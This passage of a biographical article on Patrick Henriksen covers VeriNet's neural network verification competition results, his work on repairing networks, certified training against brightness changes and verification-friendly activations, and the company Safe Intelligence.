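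The 2022 competition had more varied benchmarks, and VeriNet's share of the possible points fell from 88% to 69%, while α,β-CROWN's stayed near 98%. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists the results for each benchmark. VeriNet fell furthest behind on networks unlike the image classifiers it was developed on. On networks that mark out cars in photographs, it proved 3 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 39. On networks that help databases look up records, the figures were 57 and 152.

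VeriNet remained strong at finding counterexamples, with 228, one more than either of the tools ranked above it. It also came first on an unscored set of CIFAR-10 networks. It solved 126 of those cases, fewer than α,β-CROWN's 129, but earned more time bonuses for its speed. Again, it gave no wrong answers.

On the VeriNet team's bias field benchmark, VeriNet and α,β-CROWN each proved 69 cases safe and found one counterexample. α,β-CROWN was not designed for bias fields, so this result supports the idea of building the brightness change into the network, where any general verifier can handle it.

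Müller and colleagues observe that the top three tools, VeriNet, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, all ran on GPUs by then and combined linear bounds with branch and bound. One difference was how they used those bounds. VeriNet passed its bounds and the conditions from each split to a linear-programming solver. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team from several American universities, includes the split conditions in the bound calculation and adjusts the slopes of its relaxations by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as possible. These calculations run well on a GPU. MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, gains precision by relaxing several nodes together instead of one at a time.

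VeriNet's entry in the 2022 report links to its public code but notes that this is an old version and that "the version used for the competition is not public". Outside researchers could check the recorded results but could not run the program that produced them or find out what had changed in it.

### An outside test

Zhong, Wang and Khoo, at the National University of Singapore, used the public version of VeriNet in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023), which presents a way to shrink a network before verifying it. Their program, REDNet, deletes the ReLU nodes that are zero for every allowed input and merges those that always pass their input on. The smaller network gives the same outputs for the allowed inputs, apart from rounding errors.

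With REDNet, VeriNet proved 102 cases instead of 81, an increase of 25.9%. But 18 of the 21 extra proofs came from two networks that VeriNet could not load in their original form. On the six networks it could load, the total rose only from 81 to 84. Speed improved more clearly on those six, especially on the largest, where the average time fell from 69.7 to 21.2 seconds.

The same experiments also provide a rare independent comparison of VeriNet with α,β-CROWN. On those six networks, without any reduction and with a five-minute limit per case, VeriNet proved 81 of 177 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 170. The gap was widest on a fully connected digit network with six hidden layers, where VeriNet proved 3 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 29.

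This may not be a fair ranking of the two projects. Zhong and colleagues had removed all the cases with known counterexamples, which were VeriNet's strength, and they could not test the unpublished competition version. The size limits of their free licence for Xpress, the commercial solver that VeriNet had switched to, also kept them from running VeriNet on the other four networks in their study. Still, other researchers can use only the public version, and it was well behind on these networks.

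### VeriNet's standing now

VeriNet did not take part in the two most recent competitions, and no tool from Imperial appears in either ranking. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT from George Mason University second and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List third. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN first again, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT.

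The leading tools still combine bounds with branching, as VeriNet and its rivals did in 2022, but they can do much more. α,β-CROWN handles recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. When PyRAT runs on an ordinary processor, its bounds also allow for rounding errors, which VeriNet's never fully did.

Building a competitive verifier has also become much quicker. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it finished nine places above nnenum, the established verifier from the same university. Part of that gap is because Vibecheck entered every benchmark, while nnenum entered only about half.

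Another 2026 entrant, SuperSimple, is a basic program that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then attempts a proof using optimised bounds in the style of α,β-CROWN, without splitting the problem into smaller ones. It came ninth. Ladner and colleagues explain that if such a program can solve nearly all of a benchmark, the benchmark is too easy to be much use for measuring progress. The VeriNet team contributed two benchmarks to the 2022 competition, the bias field networks and a set of fully connected digit classifiers, and neither is on the 2026 list.

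## Training and repairing networks, and the move to Safe Intelligence (2021 to now)

VeriNet can show that a network is unsafe but cannot make it safer. From 2021 Henriksen also worked on that problem, publishing one paper on correcting a finished network's mistakes, another on training networks to withstand changes in brightness, and a third on training networks that are easier to verify.

### Repairing a finished network

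The obvious way to correct a misclassified image is to train the network a little more on it. This changes weights that also affect its answers on every other image, so the network may start misclassifying some of those. Developers can guard against this by mixing in the original training data, but they may not have it, for example if the data is confidential or another company built the network.

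*Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) presented a method that needs no training data. The user supplies a finite list of inputs that the network gets wrong, which could be counterexamples from a verifier or mistakes noticed in use. The program, I-REPAIR, then uses gradient steps to make localised changes to the weights, so that the network classifies the listed inputs correctly and its other answers change as little as possible.

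I-REPAIR reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 90% compared with other leading repair methods. In the best case, if another method's repair lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, I-REPAIR's would lower it by one.

The method is only guaranteed to correct the inputs on the list. The repaired network could still give the wrong answer for a slightly different image, and ruling that out takes a separate proof. Repair also changes the network's weights, so any robustness proofs for the old network no longer apply and the verifier has to be run again.

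### Training against changes in brightness

Adversarial training is a common way to make a network robust from the start. A program attacks the network during training and adds the adversarial examples it finds to the training images, with their correct labels. This often helps, but an attack finds only some of the inputs that fool a network. Networks trained this way often resist the attack used in training better than they resist other attacks.

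Certified training uses bounds instead of attacks. For each training image, the program calculates an upper limit on the network's error over all allowed disturbances, then adjusts the weights to lower that limit. The same bounds can later prove that the finished network is robust. Most of these methods handled only white noise, in which every pixel changes independently. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) extended them to bias fields, the smooth brightness changes that VeriNetBF verifies networks against.

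The training problem is to find the weights that minimise

average over training images x of [ max over a in A of loss(N(T(x, a)), correct class) ]

where N is the network, a is the list of numbers that describe the bias field, A is the set of values they may take, and T(x, a) is the altered image. The maximum is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so certified training uses an upper bound on it. As in VeriNetBF, an extra layer in front of the network computes the altered image from a. Methods designed for white noise then work unchanged, with a taking the place of the pixels.

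Henriksen and Lomuscio started from CROWN-IBP, a training method that Huan Zhang and colleagues had published in 2020. It bounds the output with a backward SIP pass, like the one in DeepSplit. That pass needs the range of each hidden node's input to draw its relaxations. CROWN-IBP gets these ranges from interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses plain intervals and so ignores how nodes depend on each other.

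That is a serious weakness when a single number changes the whole image. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.5 and 0.3, and a node computes the difference between them. If the whole image gets up to 0.1 brighter or darker, both pixels change by the same amount and the difference stays at 0.2. IBP treats the pixels separately, putting the first between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a range of 0 to 0.4 for the difference.

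Henriksen and Lomuscio proved that for a uniform brightness shift, IBP gives exactly the same output bounds as if every pixel could change independently by the same amount. IBP-based training therefore prepares the network for many images that a brightness shift could never produce. They argued that something similar should happen with more complicated bias fields.

Their alternative replaces IBP with a forward SIP pass, which tracks some of these dependencies. It wasn't obvious that this would help, because earlier research had found that tighter bounds do not always produce better networks.

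The method also takes more computation. The bias field has 16 numbers, so each of SIP's two formulas per node has 17 terms, and the forward pass takes about as much computation as running the network 34 times. The backward pass adds roughly one run for each of the ten classes, and the ordinary training loss needs one more, for a total of 45. White noise on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and the same calculation gives 6,157 runs. The method is practical for bias fields because they have so few inputs, but it would be far too slow for white noise.

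ROBNET, the program that implements both versions, uses SIP code from VeriNet, rewritten to process many images at once on a GPU. It adds a robustness loss, with an adjustable weight, to the ordinary training loss. For each wrong class, the robustness loss is an upper bound on how far that class's score could rise above the correct one's. Once the bounds prove that this cannot happen, this loss is zero, so training concentrates on the images that still lack a proof. ROBNET skips the robustness loss for images that the network misclassifies even without a disturbance.

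### What the training achieved

The main experiment used a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 ReLU nodes. The overall brightness factor could range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 numbers from −ε/15 to ε/15. Henriksen and Lomuscio list values of ε from 1 to 40 without giving a unit. These are most likely percentages, because if they were plain numbers, even ε = 1 would allow a completely black image. If so, the largest setting could multiply a pixel's brightness by anything from 0.2 to 1.8.

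With ordinary training, the network classified 82.9% of the test images correctly. The table gives results in per cent, and both robust methods used a robustness weight of 1. "Proved" is the share of test images that were proved robust.

| ε | Ordinary training: proved | IBP-based: accuracy | IBP-based: proved | SIP-based: accuracy | SIP-based: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
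| 5 | 41.2 | 72.1 | 71.3 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 79.6 | 75.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 78.7 | 70.2 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 46.3 | 35.2 | 76.6 | 62.9 |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 31% higher certified robustness", is a difference in percentage points at the largest disturbance, with each method at its best weight. The SIP-based network was proved robust on 66.1% of images and the IBP-based network on 35.2%, so SIP gave proofs for nearly twice as many. None of the five weights the researchers tried got IBP above 35.2%, so a badly chosen weight does not explain its poor result.

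Henriksen and Lomuscio calculated all the proofs with the SIP-based bounds and no branching. The zeros for ordinary training mean that this method proved none of those images safe, but a complete verifier might still prove some. The choice of bounds may also favour the networks trained with them, but IBP's bounds are never tighter, so they would not have given the IBP-trained networks any more proofs. The difference in accuracy, 76.6% against 46.3%, does not depend on any bounds.

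The method did even better on brain scans, where a network with 311,000 ReLU nodes sorted MRI slices into four classes. At the largest disturbance, SIP-based training gave proofs for 96.6% of the test slices, compared with 44.3% for IBP, and its accuracy was 97.4%, almost the same as the 97.8% from ordinary training. At the smallest disturbance, IBP was slightly ahead, with proofs for 98.1% of the slices, compared with 97.5%.

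Small differences like that probably mean little. The network trained for ε = 40 was verified on 96.6% of slices, against 94.0% for the one trained for ε = 20, even though the larger range contains the smaller. The ε = 20 network should have been able to do at least as well, so the results of training seem to vary by a few percentage points.

SIP-based training is also slow. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took about 30 seconds with ordinary training, 97 to 137 with IBP and 253 to 273 with SIP. On a larger network with 230,000 ReLU nodes, a pass took 31 seconds with ordinary training, 149 with IBP and 703 with SIP. The robust stage had 200 passes, so the larger network would need about 39 hours with SIP and eight with IBP on a single graphics card.

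At the largest disturbance, SIP-based training still lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about six points and left at least a third of the test images without a proof of robustness. It also does not prepare a network for noise, blur or rotation.

### Networks that are easier to verify

In *Verification-friendly Networks*, Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2023) changed the activation function instead. They used a Parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope, p, rather than setting them to zero. The network learns p during training. With p = 0 the function is an ordinary ReLU, and with p = 1 it is a straight line.

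The slope affects how much error a linear relaxation adds. If a node's input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the gap between the two parallel lines that VeriNet would draw is

(1 − p) × (−u × l) / (u − l)

for any p between 0 and 1. This is the ordinary ReLU's gap multiplied by 1 − p. In the toy network y = 0.2 − h1 + h2, each ReLU had a gap of 0.5, which gave a lower bound of −0.3 and forced VeriNet to split. With p = 0.7 each gap shrinks to 0.15 and the lower bound rises to 0.05, so the proof succeeds without any splitting.

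Setting p = 1 would remove the error completely, but the whole network would be linear and could not learn anything complicated. Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio therefore added a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, that pushes the slopes towards values with a smaller relaxation error. The ordinary loss still pulls them towards values that classify well.

In an early version of the paper, listed at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022, the team reports that verification with a leading SIP-based verifier took about a tenth of the computation and that 30% to 100% fewer cases timed out, without loss of accuracy. When they combined the method with adversarial training, certified robustness was up to 36% higher than with adversarial training on ordinary ReLU networks.

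Henriksen explained in STAI CDT's *Patrick Henriksen presents paper, ‘Verification-friendly Networks’* (2023) that he and his co-authors wanted to make larger networks practical to verify. Parametric ReLUs reduce the computation this takes, but only for someone who can still choose the activation function and train the network, so they don't help verify an ordinary ReLU network that is already in use.

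The comparison with adversarial training also leaves out the more obvious alternative, certified training, which Henriksen had worked on himself. In a June 2023 interview, SAIL Group's *SAIL (formerly VAS) Group has a paper on verification-friendly networks accepted*, he and Leofante said they next aimed to examine how the two approaches relate. Other researchers have since worked on verification-friendly networks too. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) produced networks that are easier to verify than the originals and predict about as well.

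### The doctorate

In December 2023 the doctoral centre announced that Henriksen had successfully defended his thesis, *Robust Neural Networks: Verification, Training, and Repair*, which made him the centre's first graduate. The thesis does not appear to be in Spiral, Imperial's public repository, although the repair and bias field papers are.

In an interview with STAI CDT (2023), he described a robust network as one that performs well when something disturbs its inputs, such as background noise, changing light or a deteriorating sensor. The thesis proposes ways to prove this property and train for it, and a method for repairing unwanted behaviour after training. He mentioned voice assistants, ChatGPT and self-driving vehicles as uses of neural networks, but almost all of his own published experiments were on image classifiers.

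### Safe Intelligence

Lomuscio founded Safe Intelligence while Henriksen was still a student. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for SAFE INTELLIGENCE LIMITED (13521100)*, Lomuscio was appointed director on 20 July 2021. He was still the only director in June 2024 and is also the chief technology officer. The chief executive is Steven Willmott, who previously led the company's product and engineering work and before that founded the software company 3scale.

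In February 2025 the company announced that it had raised £4.15 million in seed funding. Amadeus Capital Partners' *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* (2025) names Amadeus as the lead investor, alongside OTB Ventures and Vsquared Ventures. The company was selling command-line tools and a platform that looked for weaknesses in a model and then retrained it to remove them, a step it calls "robustification". The tools worked on neural networks and decision trees that process images or tables of data. The company planned to extend some of the techniques to language models later.

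In *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, Imperial's own report on the funding, Silverman mentions two uses for the platform, in models that help lenders make decisions and in systems under development to control autonomous cargo aircraft. For an aircraft landing at sunset, the platform is meant to cover the full range of lighting changes a sunset could create, instead of testing one sunset at a time. Henriksen worked on a similar problem with bias fields, and Silverman writes that the platform uses verification techniques from Imperial's Department of Computing. Neither announcement mentions Henriksen or VeriNet, so it is unclear how much of his work is in the product. They also give no measurements of how well it performs for customers.

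The company's published research offers more to go on. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, presented H²V, a method for checking whether a network's answer survives geometric changes such as rotating or resizing an image. Two numbers, an angle and a scale, describe every combination of those two changes. H²V draws a single winding curve through the space of combinations, so that it only has to search along one line. It then relies on a limit to how fast the network's output can change along the curve:

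|f(s) − f(t)| ≤ H × |s − t|<sup>1/d</sup>

Here s and t are positions on the curve, f is the output to be checked, d is the number of dimensions (two in this example) and H is a constant. If the correct class leads by 3 at one position and the formula shows that the lead can fall by at most 2 before the next, the correct class stays ahead everywhere in between.

H²V has to estimate H, and it could miss a failure if the estimate is too low. SIP's bounds are valid by construction, apart from rounding errors, but H²V can handle much larger networks. According to a 2026 conference profile by AI Engineer, the company reported using it on image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, including vision transformers, while VeriNetBF's limit in 2021 was 11 million. The method is provably sound only under certain conditions, according to the profile.

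In 2026 the company also released an early version of Spec27, a product for checking AI agents and applications built on language models. Users describe how the system should behave, and Spec27 generates tests from that description. Willmott explains in *Spec27* that these systems are particularly hard to check because the models are enormous, the number of possible inputs is too, and the user often has no access to the model itself. SIP cannot work without that access because it needs the network's weights. Spec27 may make testing broader and more systematic, but it doesn't prove how a system will behave on inputs it hasn't tested.

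### Henriksen's part in the company

The 2023 bias field paper lists Henriksen under both Imperial and Safe Intelligence, so he had a connection with the company before he finished his doctorate. In the December 2023 interview, he told STAI CDT that he had started working there full-time and would continue to research and implement methods for making machine learning robust. None of these sources gives his job title or mentions a patent in his name.

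Henriksen published at least one later paper, *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, at the AAAI conference in February 2025. Back-substitution is the backward form of SIP, so he was still publishing on the subject of his doctorate more than a year after finishing it. He is not an author of the H²V paper.

It is unclear whether Henriksen still works at the company. *Making AI safe and secure*, a third-party copy of its team page from April 2026, lists 13 staff members and two advisers, but not Henriksen. This is only weak evidence that he has left, because the copy may be incomplete and company team pages often leave people out. One of the advisers is Daniel Rueckert, his co-author on VeriNetBF. Henriksen does not appear to have made any public statements about wider AI risk or AI policy.
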